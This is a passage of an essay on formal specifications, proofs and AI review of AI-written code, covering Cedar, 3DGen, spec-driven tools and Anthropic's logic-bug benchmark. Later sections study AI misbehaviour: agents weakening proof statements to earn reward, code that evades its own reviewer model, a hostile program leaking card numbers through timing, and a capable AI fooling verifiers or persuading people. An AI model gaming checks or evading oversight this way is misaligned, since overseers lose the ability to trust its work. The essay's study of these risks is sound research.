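All these experiments used short specifications. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes reviewing a long one at Succinct, the company behind SP1. Succinct had a paper with 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed, and used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to state and prove the main theorems in Lean. The proofs needed little human attention, and the work exposed an error in the cryptography paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than one of its protocols provides.

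Most of the human effort went into the theorem statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of them. Claude's definitions were usable but cluttered, so the team spent much of its time making them readable. Some were also wrong in ways that were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there is", the same kind of mistake that made the theorem about continuous functions trivial. It also defined attackers who, at some stages of the protocol, knew less than a real attacker would, which made the specification too weak.

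The team found most of these problems only after it had Claude build an audit page that showed each English theorem next to its Lean version. Dalal recommends building such a page early. The other, stronger recommendation is that people should write the statements and definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

This is one company's experience with its own paper, and nobody has counted the errors the audit missed. The reviewers also knew what each theorem meant because their company had written the English versions, an advantage most reviewers of AI-written code lack. Dalal found the review much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. The whole project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a typical formalisation. Newer models may write better definitions, since they have improved on textbook statements, but a new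 protocol has no textbook definitions for them to follow.

### What the person has to understand

The aids differ most in what they demand of the person who uses them:

| What the person sees | What they must understand to answer correctly |
|---|---|
| A formula or postcondition | The notation, and everything the specification allows, including behaviour they would never think of |
| A postcondition with an English comment | The same, because the comment may leave something out |
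| English and formal statements side by side | Both languages, and small differences such as the order of "for every" and "there is" |
| A mismatch that claimcheck reports | Two English descriptions, and whether the difference matters |
| One input and one output | What they want in that case |

The task in the last row is the easiest, and the only one that a shop owner with no technical training could do reliably. Its weakness is coverage, since each answer settles one case and somebody has to choose the cases. TiCoder chooses them by comparing programs, but a solver could also find them by searching for the strangest results that a formal specification accepts. For the shared-elements postcondition, the user might be asked whether `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` may give an empty list. Anyone who wants the shared elements would say no, and would see the gap in the specification without reading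 any Python. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example runs alongside the specification for a robot. None of the researchers discussed here have tested whether this makes people better at rejecting wrong specifications.

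## Which software can be specified well enough, and at what cost?

People misjudge even two- or three-line postconditions, so a specification is worth reviewing only if it is much shorter or much clearer than the code. It also has to stay the same while the code changes, or the reviewer has to keep rereading it.

### From sorting to shopkeeping

A sorting routine meets both conditions. Its result must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

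```
for i in range(len(result) - 1):
    assert result[i] <= result[i + 1]
assert Counter(result) == Counter(original)
```

`Counter` records how often each number occurs. A fast sorting routine can take hundreds of lines, and programmers can replace it with a faster one without changing these three lines. All three are necessary. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates property-based testing with a sorting test that checks only the order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

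How a rule is written also affects its clarity. Maoz and Shevrin, whose work Chechik and colleagues summarise, tested how well 181 people understood logical formulas. Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most.

A user interface is much harder to specify. A machine can check that a checkout page has a "Pay" button and that the button works, but not that customers find the page easy to use. A picture of the intended page would be more precise, but it would be as detailed as the page itself and would go out of date with every redesign.

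Recommendation systems have a different problem, because nobody can say in advance which products each customer should see. They learn their behaviour from data, and researchers at the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe were unsure what would count as a bug in such a component. But people can often state limits on its behaviour. A shop could require that its system never recommend an out-of-stock product, just as engineers can specify a maximum dose for a learned system that controls a drug pump.

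Business processes are easy to state one rule at a time, but they accumulate exceptions. Suppose the shop refuses refunds on sale items, counts postal returns from the day of delivery and lets managers override both rules. Each exception adds a line to both the code and the specification, and the owner may change any of them next month. According to Imperial College London, a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Scenarios may still be worth writing for such a process because the owner can read them.

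### Network formats

Network messages are good candidates for specification because published standards already describe them, and mistakes in the code that reads them can be serious. In 2019, developers fixed an out-of-bounds memory access that had been in Linux's TCP header parsing code for nearly 20 years.

Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, had GPT-4 agents translate the standards for 20 network formats into 3D, the language from which EverParse generates verified parsers. This fragment describes part of a TCP header:

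```
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8 Length;
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;
```

The first byte gives the length of this part, and the next two give the largest segment of data the sender will accept. `BE` means the more significant byte comes first. If the author forgot those two letters, EverParse would still produce a verified parser, but the parser would read the bytes for 1,460 as 46,085. This simplified fragment also accepts any value for `Length`, although the standard requires 4.

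To test a draft specification, a solver finds packets that the draft accepts and packets that it rejects. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, then labels each packet as valid or invalid, and the agents revise the draft until it agrees with the labels. The agents succeeded for 9 of the 20 formats. For the other 11, Wireshark's labels disagreed with the standard, usually because Wireshark accepted packets that the standard forbids. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, the agents had at least one passing specification for every format.

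The test oracle was therefore wrong for more than half of the formats, and correcting it took some judgement. For example, the standard for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 of the protocol but doesn't clearly require programs to reject packets with any other version number. Wireshark accepts such packets, the agents' specifications rejected them, and the researchers sided with the agents.

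3D is such a small language that a solver can usually either find a packet on which two specifications differ or prove that none exists. For eight formats, the agents had produced several specifications that passed all the tests, but for seven of those formats the specifications were not all equivalent. A reviewer could settle such a difference by ruling on a single packet, much as the shop's owner ruled on day 30. Comparing the generated specifications with ones that EverParse's developers had written by hand exposed three mistakes in the handwritten specifications and showed that two of the generated ones lacked a necessary constraint.

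Before this, Microsoft had spent 18 months describing its own products' network formats in about 5,000 lines of 3D. AI can reduce the work of writing such descriptions, but Fakhoury and colleagues note that someone still has to audit them.

### Permissions at Amazon

Cedar, a language developed at Amazon, lets programmers write policies about who may do what, such as a policy that interns may not create task lists. Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does.

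*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the engine twice, first as a simple model in Lean, which serves as the specification, and again as production code in Rust. The team proved properties of the model, for example that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. To check that the Rust code behaves like the model, the team generates millions of policies and requests every day and compares the two versions' answers.

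The model has 1,673 lines and the production Rust code has 15,693, but 4,114 of those belong to a parser that the model leaves out. Excluding the parser, the model is about a seventh as long as the code it describes, so a reviewer still has much less to read. The proofs take another 5,714 lines, but nobody has to review those.

Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, including one that made Cedar's policy checker run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed that bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input. Comparing the model with the Rust code revealed ten more bugs, and property-based tests of the Rust code revealed another eleven.

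When the two versions disagree, someone has to decide which is right. In one case, the model wrongly rejected the valid network address `::`. In another, the two versions measured the length of text differently. The letter é, for instance, is one character to a reader but can take two bytes. Neither answer was clearly wrong, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users.

The comparison also missed some bugs. For example, the Rust code handled Cedar's `in` operator incorrectly, but the tests never generated an input that exposed the mistake. Disselkoen and colleagues chose not to prove the Rust code correct because the tools available then couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. The recent AI-written proofs about compiled programs suggest that a team starting today might choose differently.

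### What a postcondition tends to leave out

Cedar's engine receives a request and returns a decision, so its specification only has to relate the decision to the request. Most programs also act on the world. If a postcondition only requires the refund function to return "granted" on day 30, code that returns "granted" but pays the customer twice satisfies it. To exclude double payments, the specification has to describe the payment company's records, which are outside the program. Lahiri lists side effects and concurrency among the open problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that runs in response to events.

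The specification of a concurrent system has to hold for every order in which operations can overlap. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that researchers lack good frameworks even for stating what such systems should do, and that this is why the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified.

A performance requirement such as "answer within 200 milliseconds" is easy to state but hard to prove, because performance depends on the machine, the network and the number of users. Teams usually measure it instead.

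Security is hard to specify because an attacker may use something the specification doesn't mention. Suppose a website has a function that checks a secret code of eight lower-case letters. The obvious postcondition is that the function returns true if and only if the typed code equals the stored one. A function that compares the codes letter by letter and stops at the first difference satisfies this, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the code one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26^8, or about 209 billion. Security engineers know this attack and can require that the comparison always take the same time, but someone who had never heard of it would have no reason to mention time.

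### One small change

Most programming consists of changing existing code, and requests for changes usually leave out what should stay the same. Suppose that the shop's owner asks for members to have 60 days to return goods instead of 30. The existing rule grants refunds up to and including day 30. The request then means:

| Customer | Day of return | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0–30 | granted | granted |
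| Member | 31–60 | refused | granted |
| Member | 61 or later | refused | refused |
| Not a member | any | as in the existing rule | the same |

The owner mentioned only the second row. A machine can check the others by using the old function as a test oracle:

```
for days in range(366):
    assert new_rule(days, member=False) == old_rule(days)
    if 31 <= days <= 60:
        assert new_rule(days, member=True)
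    else:
        assert new_rule(days, member=True) == old_rule(days)
```

This makes 732 checks, 30 on what must change and 702 on what must stay the same. They would catch an agent that gave everyone 60 days.

The old function is a good oracle only if it was correct. If it still had the `<` that refused refunds on day 30, this test would require the new code to repeat the mistake. Members could then return a kettle on day 29 or day 31, but not on day 30. The table also leaves open whether a customer who joins after buying the kettle counts as a member, and only the owner can answer that.

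"Nothing else should change" also covers behaviour well outside this function. Refund amounts, customer emails and sales reports should all stay the same. A team can record what the old program does and compare it with the new one, but somebody has to decide which differences matter, because some, such as the time printed on a receipt, are harmless. Lahiri argues that specifications of changes therefore have to build on the existing code, tests and specifications as well as the request.

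### Spec-driven development

Several coding tools now have people and agents write a specification before the agent writes code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, which produces text files. According to Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit*, a "constitution" sets out principles for the whole project, and a specification for each feature contains scenarios, edge cases, numbered requirements and measurable outcomes. A technical plan and a list of tasks follow. Kiro's *Concepts* says that Amazon's Kiro produces three files, which contain requirements, a design and a list of tasks.

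GitHub calls these specifications "living, executable artifacts", which is generous for prose that no machine can check code against.

Kiro makes its requirements partly checkable by using a fixed pattern, "WHEN something happens, THE system SHALL do something", which is easier to translate into logic than free prose. An AI model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If two or three meanings account for most of the translations, Kiro prompts the user to choose between them. The solver also searches for situations that no rule covers and for rules that conflict. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives the example of a site for property owners, where one requirement is to remove the record when an owner deletes a property and another is to keep it for audits.

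These checks work without information about what the user wants, because no program can satisfy contradictory rules. But they depend on facts that people rarely write down, for example that nobody can cancel an order before placing it. Without such facts, the solver may generate questions about situations that can't happen. Kiro also turns some requirements into property-based tests. In Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, a test that saved and retrieved values failed on the 75th generated input and exposed a bug that could have led to security problems.

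There is little evidence that spec-driven development improves code. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, analysed Reddit discussions and examined 266 active public repositories. Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in AI models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven work took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, and that they "couldn't prove it improved the code". The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from thinking about the goal before delegating the work, in which case any kind of planning might help as much.

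*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a more controlled result from 128 runs on 32 features. Adding checks against the existing code at each stage of spec-driven development raised quality, as judged by an AI model, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The study did not test whether writing a specification works better than an ordinary prompt.

Many of these specifications also fail the conditions at the start of this section. An AI judge estimated that 77.6 percent of those in the 266 repositories included details of how to build the software. Three quarters of the specifications with such details named classes, functions, library versions or similar items, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Only one change was recorded for 81.5 percent of the files. That figure overstates how many were neglected, because moving a file hides its earlier history,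 but practitioners also complained that specifications went out of date. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification in which a session expires after 30 minutes, while the code allows 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or the team may have changed its mind without updating the specification.

### One rule, three ways

A team doesn't have to choose one kind of specification for a whole program. Take the rule that stock never becomes negative, which Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, uses to try out several methods. As a scenario, it might read:

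```
Scenario: Someone else has reserved the last kettle
  Given the shop has 1 kettle in stock
  And Ana has reserved a kettle
  When Ben tries to reserve a kettle
  Then the shop refuses the reservation
```

The owner can check this scenario in seconds, and a programmer can write it and its step definitions in minutes. Maintaining a few such scenarios takes little work, though the work grows with their number. This one covers a single sequence of events.

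A property-based test covers many more:

```
@given(integers(0, 100), integers(0, 200))
def test_stock(start, attempts):
    shop = Inventory(start)
    granted = 0
    for _ in range(attempts):
        if shop.reserve():
            granted += 1
        assert shop.stock >= 0
    assert granted == min(start, attempts)
```

The test chooses a starting stock and a number of attempts to reserve an item, and checks the stock after each attempt. Eisele points out that a program that refuses every reservation would also keep the stock from going negative. The last line excludes that program by requiring the shop to grant as many reservations as it can.

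The person writing the test needs to find a general rule, which takes more thought than writing an example. The inputs here are two numbers, but for other programs, generating good inputs can be much of the work. About a third of the conditions that one of Cedar's generators produced were just "true" or "false" and tested very little, so the team had to write another generator. Once written, a test like this needs attention only when the rule or the way of calling the program changes.

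For a proof, the rule becomes an invariant of the inventory. In Dafny, the method that reserves an item could have this contract:

```
method Reserve() returns (ok: bool)
  modifies this
  requires stock >= 0
  ensures stock >= 0
  ensures ok <==> old(stock) > 0
  ensures stock == if ok then old(stock) - 1 else old(stock)
```

`old(stock)` is the stock before the call. If the stock starts at zero or more, and every method that changes it keeps it at zero or more, it can never become negative. The contract is short, but only someone who knows Dafny can write or review it. Each new method that changes the stock, such as one for returned goods, needs its own contract and proof.

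Neither the property-based test nor this proof covers two customers ordering at once. Eisele's first version, in Java, had the same fault that overdrew Alice's bank account. It checked the stock and reduced it in separate steps, so two customers could both get the last item. Eisele's test reproduces the fault reliably by making both customers wait after the check. Developers can use a TLA+ model to search for such sequences of steps, but someone has to keep the model up to date with the code. A one-line database constraint takes less work and rejects any update that would make the stock negative, whichever program attempts it.

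If the shop starts taking orders for goods that haven't arrived, negative stock may become a sensible way to record them. The rule against negative stock would then be wrong, and the team would have to revise every version of it.

### Dividing the effort

Few studies have measured how much time and effort formal specification and proof take. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan) cites an estimate that formal specifications lengthen development by up to 30 percent, which AI has probably reduced. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data, mostly about seL4, that the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length, so a program ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort. AI now does much of that work, but people still have to read the specification, and the same data suggest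 that its length grows in proportion to the code.

It therefore makes sense to save the more demanding specifications for the parts where a fault would do the most harm. For the shop, the division might look like this:

| Part of the program | What a fault could cause | What to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of a product page | An ugly page | Very little; someone looks at the page |
| Refund rules | Wrongly refused customers | Scenarios on both sides of each limit, which the owner approves |
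| Stock | Sales of goods the shop doesn't have | A property-based test, a database constraint and a model of simultaneous orders |
| Access to customers' data | A leak of private information | A proof, or a short model to test the code against, as with Cedar |

The same rule can deserve different treatment elsewhere. If the shop sells one kettle too many, it can apologise and refund the buyer, but a hospital that promises the same unit of blood to two patients may not be able to correct the mistake.

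Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed decided by a task's size or complexity instead, writing specifications for large features and skipping them for small changes and bug fixes. This saves effort, but size is a poor guide to risk. Changing `<=` to `<` in the refund rule removes only one character, and an equally small mistake in Cedar could give an intern access to every customer's records.

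## Can reviewing the specification replace reviewing the code?

At least one security company has already stopped reading its code: StrongDM, which makes software that controls who has access to a company's systems. In February 2026, three of its engineers described a "Software Factory" in which coding agents write, test and release the product. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, people design the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores, but they don't write or review code.

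Scenarios cover only the cases in them, so the argument for leaving code unread is stronger with a proof. It has four premises:

- *Coverage:* the specification includes everything that matters about what the program does.
- *Validation:* a person has checked the specification, and it matches what people want.
- *Proof:* a checker has accepted a proof that the code meets the specification.
- *Trusted base:* the checker works, and its model of the computer matches the real one.

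If all four are true, the program does what people want, and nobody has to read the code to find that out.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't mean that nobody needs to read the code, because people also read code to learn how a system works. In Chen and Stratton's study of 655 firms, more than four in five reviews came from someone who already knew the code. If a team stops reading its code, eventually nobody on the team will know it, and if the agent then can't fix a fault, nobody will know where to start looking.

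Some premises are much safer than others. A machine establishes that the code meets the specification. The trusted base can fail, as it did in Lean's runtime, but thousands of projects share it and benefit when someone repairs it. Validation is shakier. Python programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions they saw, though asking about single cases seems to help. Coverage looks weakest, because comparing every line of a specification with what the shop's owner wants won't show that everyone forgot about goods returned by post.

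The premises don't have to be certain, because code review is fallible too. Suppose coverage fails for 5 percent of changes, validation for 3 percent and the trusted base for 0.1 percent. Then between 5 and 8.1 percent of changes have at least one false premise, depending on how much the failures overlap. Reviewing specifications would be better than a code review that misses a serious fault in 10 percent of changes, but worse than a code review that misses one in 4 percent. Nobody seems to have measured these rates on the same software, so both sides rely mainly on argument.

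### The case for leaving code unread

Kleppmann argues that once AI-written code comes with a proof, people could leave it unread, as programmers already do with the machine code from a compiler. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification, where people must still check whether the proved properties are the ones they cared about. He considers this progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. AI could also translate between logic and English, and he thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable.

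The comparison with a compiler is only partly right. Source code determines nearly everything a user would notice. If the code contains `days <= 30`, the compiled program must treat day 30 as meeting that condition. A specification usually leaves more decisions to the coding agent. The first two refund scenarios, for example, allowed 21 different policies. The comparison works better for a language like 3D, in which the description of a format determines what the parser accepts.

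Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was more concerned about how little verification was happening. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, his February 2026 essay, describes how Anthropic's agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could handle large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, but AI could not yet prove it correct. "No one is formally verifying the result," de Moura wrote of AI-generated software in general. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries have since made that less true.

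De Moura responds to doubts about the checker by saying that Lean users need to trust only its kernel and can run other checkers on the same proof. In an October interview, he said that two of these checkers are themselves verified and that a third is coming (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). These checkers make the trusted base safer but do not improve coverage.

De Moura also expects verified components to fit together reliably, because each would have a proof against a shared specification. A reader in a forum thread about the essay calls this a mistake. The components will fit together in the ways the specification covers, but it may not cover enough. Suppose one component calculates the days since a purchase and is specified only to return a whole number that is at least zero, while the refund rule accepts any such number. Both proofs succeed, but if the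 first component counts calendar dates and the owner meant completed 24-hour periods, the shop will refuse some refunds that it should grant.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem takes one line to state: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The proof takes hundreds of pages that few people can audit. If the proof were written in Lean, a person would only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem, and Lean's kernel would check the proof. Miranda describes this as scaling human oversight "by shrinking what humans have to oversee". People would still need to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and Miranda warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

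Software is a harder case. Specifications of real programs are rarely so short, and the proofs about Signal depend on 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Programs also differ from proofs because people run them. A clumsy proof of Fermat's theorem establishes the same result as an elegant one and has no other effects, but a program that meets its specification can also do things the specification doesn't cover.

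Somebody has to think of everything that belongs in a formal description, even if Miranda is right that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle have one.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* makes the case from AI safety. Its title is an umbrella term for proposals to audit the work of AI systems with formal methods. The essay argues that people will need ways to check what models produce, because models are becoming more capable and researchers may not find a way to make them reliably pursue what people want. A proof checker is attractive because its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

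### Objections and their best answers

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that people come to believe a theorem because mathematicians read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. The best answer is that a machine can now check every step, so people no longer need to read the proof.

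De Millo and colleagues also argued that what people want from a program is informal, so the step from there to a formal specification must be informal too. The social process they described still matters for this step, which proof checkers don't cover. Many engineers have examined the public standards for network messages, but perhaps two people will ever read the specification for one shop's refunds.

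Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) objects that a proof can be about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but not about a running program, which is a physical process whose behaviour can only be established by observation. This is correct, so the model of the computer belongs in the trusted base. But it is no reason to prefer code review, because reading the source code won't reveal a faulty memory chip either.

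Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which the oversight essay recommends, addresses more ambitious proposals to prove that an AI system's actions won't cause harm in the physical world. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules to reason from, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that one such proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

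For software, the best answer is to limit the claim to how the software behaves. A proof can establish that a drug pump's controller never commands a rate above 5 millilitres an hour. It can't establish that this dose is safe for a particular patient, but neither can reading the controller's code, because that is a medical question. The FAR.AI talk broadly supports using AI to build verified software with claims limited in this way, but argues that this can't replace other work on AI safety.

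The oversight essay admits that specification is extremely difficult, even for experts, and that the whole programme probably depends on better tools for it, which are still missing. A reader replied that better tools would only move the problem, because formalisation turns the hard question of whether something is true of the world into two questions: whether it follows from the specification, and whether the specification captures the world. A machine can check only the first, so the reader wanted research on validation. The essay's author agreed with everything the reader had said.

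Moving the problem still helps the reviewer. Someone who reviews `days < 30` has to work out what the code does and also know what the owner wants. With a proof, the reviewer can concentrate on what the owner wants. But reading the code can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify, which reviewing the specification cannot. By reading the code, a person discovered that Jitskit's very fast database had stopped storing data.

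### When the author looks for gaps

The discussion so far has assumed that the code's author makes only honest mistakes. A specification constrains only what it mentions, so an author who wants to do harm can use whatever it leaves out. Suppose a specification rejects 99 percent of the wrong programs that people might write by accident. An honest mistake then has a one-in-100 chance of getting through, but a hostile author can search for a program in the remaining 1 percent and succeed every time.

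Suppose a refund function can read customers' records, and its specification requires it to return true if and only if the purchase was at most 30 days ago. A function that always returns the right answer but also sends card numbers to a stranger meets this specification. The best defence is to forbid everything the specification doesn't allow. Dafny does this for changes to existing memory, and an operating system can do something similar by denying the program network access.

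A specification can still miss effects that nobody thought to forbid. The function could give only correct answers and never use the network, but delay each answer by zero to nine tenths of a second, depending on a different digit of a stored card number each time. An accomplice could then work out a 16-digit number by requesting 16 refunds and timing the answers. A person reading the code would at least have a chance to question the delay, although a hostile author would try to disguise it.

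An agent can exploit gaps in a specification even without hostile aims. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for a successful proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. A specification also involves many choices that look technical. To prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, someone must first decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, which operations can't be interrupted, and what happens if the computer runs out of memory. If the agent makes these choices, it can assume away the difficult cases.

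The oversight essay lists similar flaws in its own programme. An AI system far more capable than people might write code that is dangerous in a way nobody specified or could specify. It might also persuade a person to act on its behalf, or find a fault in the verifier. To look for such faults, the essay's author and a collaborator have begun fuzzing Lean in search of a proof of "False", which should be unprovable. Anyone with such a proof could prove anything, including that a malicious program is safe. Another reader worried that the research might make badly behaved agents better programmers, and the essay's author shares that concern.

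### Letting AI read the code

Teams can also keep reviewing code but leave much of the reading to AI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. An AI model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and over 80 percent of developers' reactions have been positive. The model does much better when it can read the whole repository than when it sees only the changed lines.

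A reviewer that lists every possible problem finds more bugs but also wastes more of the developers' time. Trębacz proposes that a comment should be worth more than the cost of checking it and the harm it may do if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that the comment is right, B the cost of the bug, V the cost of checking the comment, and H the harm from a wrong one. On this rule, the comment is worth making if

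pB > V + (1 − p)H

If V and H are an hour each, a comment about a bug that would waste 20 hours is worthwhile when it has more than about a 10 percent chance of being right. For a bug that would waste only two hours, the chance has to be above 67 percent.

Checking the reviewer's comments can take a long time. Trębacz recalled several that seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed that the model was right. Some developers at OpenAI have therefore started to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release, which it doesn't guarantee. The reviewer and the coding agent are also part of the same model, Codex, so there is a risk that the agent will write code that avoids the reviewer's objections. Trębacz said that missed problems weren't yet prominent, but that OpenAI had to keep measuring them.

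AI reviewers also have to guess what the code is for. A developer writing for O'Reilly had Claude Code build an app that shows when to leave home for the bus. The app predicted the wait accurately, but for buses going in the opposite direction, because the agent had chosen the wrong stop. The developer argues that no tool can find this kind of fault by examining code alone, and cites a 2006 estimate that about half of security defects are design flaws, which the article treats as violations of intent. One example is a web page that lets any user delete another user's data because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so.

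### Anthropic's test on logic bugs

Recent evidence suggests that the article underestimates what AI can infer from code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, as the refund function that used `<` did. These bugs rarely cause the crashes and other failures that automated tools detect.

As Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, explains, the researchers collected 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, a library for images, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix and compared four methods:

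- *Agentic code review:* the model reads the code and looks for bugs.
- *Informal correctness proofs:* the model tries to argue that the code obeys its rules, without a formal proof that a machine could check.
- *Fuzzing:* a fuzzer generates inputs and uses checks that the model has written.
- *Symbolic execution:* a tool treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and has a solver work out which inputs lead to each part of the program.

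In half of the trials, the model had to infer the rules from the code. In the others, the researchers supplied the invariant that the bug violated. The model had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the old and fixed versions.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the invariant supplied |
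|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods worked best. Even the 13 findings listed under symbolic execution came from the model's reading of the code, and the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two. A fuzzer with the right check still has to generate an input that violates it, which seems to have been the main difficulty.

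The researchers also had nine models review the code without the invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A Russian news report, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026), adds that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. So AI can find some violations of a rule without being given the rule.

The set of bugs is small, and Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs, so part of the improvement may come from memory. With up to 3,000 inputs per bug, the model could also have found a few by luck, although this was probably rare, since the other two methods scored zero. Models have probably also learned a lot from public documents about how databases and image formats should work, but they couldn't learn from those documents which bus the developer wanted to catch.

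The models also found 316 bugs that were not in the benchmark, in older versions of the programs they tested. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In separate work on current software, Claude found a macOS flaw that let any local user take full control of the computer.

Other discoveries were flaws in tools that people rely on to check code. The Linux kernel has a verifier that examines small programs, called eBPF programs, before the kernel runs them. Informal proofs revealed more than a hundred cases in which this verifier breaks its own rules. In one, it concluded that the lower 32 bits of a certain memory address are never all zero because the address itself is never zero. That doesn't follow for a 64-bit address, so the verifier could approve a program that reads memory it shouldn't. The flaw had been there since 2020. Claude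 also found dozens of cases in which the Rust compiler accepts programs that break the language's safety guarantees. AI code review can therefore help a team that relies on proofs by finding faults in the trusted base.

Fuzzing is still useful for other kinds of bug. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system BigSleep found 45 and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only a quarter of the reported bugs overlapped, although experiments on vulnerabilities found since 2023 put the overlap at about 60 percent.

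Anthropic's benchmark measures how many bugs a method finds, not how often its warnings are right. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had language models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them. The models consistently reported bugs in correct programs, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones.

A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose that in each round a faulty program becomes correct with probability r, and a correct one becomes faulty with probability d. If these rates stay the same, the share of correct programs approaches

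r / (r + d)

If r is 0.2 and d is 0.3, only 40 percent of programs will be correct in the long run, even if all of them start out correct. Mahon often observed cycles in which the model kept adding and removing the same change. With a specification or a good set of tests, a team could reject changes that break a working program and stop when the program meets its requirements.

### Does it help to write the invariants first?

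In Anthropic's test, supplying an invariant nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review, from 11 to 20, and raised the number found by informal proofs from 8 to 21. This is good evidence that a stated rule helps an AI reviewer, but it overstates what a team can expect, because the researchers knew about each bug and supplied the rule it broke. Someone who writes invariants for a new program doesn't know which ones the code will violate, and may leave those out.

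The results are less encouraging when AI has to work out the invariants itself. In that case, informal proofs found three fewer bugs than plain code review. The difference is too small to show that the proofs are worse, but it gives no reason to require them before every review. According to Antipov, Anthropic recommends that defenders start with both methods.

Other projects have had more success with invariants that AI writes. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, in which an agent that considers code secure must state the conditions that judgement depends on. The system adds these conditions to the code as assertions, such as a check that two parts of a program agree on the number of channels. A fuzzer then tries to violate each assertion and is rewarded for coming closer. On two benchmarks of security bugs, CODE-AUGUR found 34 to 370 percent more bugs than existing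 methods.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. CODE-AUGUR's fuzzer steers towards a particular assertion, and its benchmarks contain different bugs. Its agent also writes its assumptions in a form a machine can test, so a wrong assumption can show up as a failed assertion, whereas an informal proof with a wrong assumption may just look convincing. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes an earlier project in which Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer general properties of Python libraries and test them on generated inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, and developers have since fixed several of those bugs.

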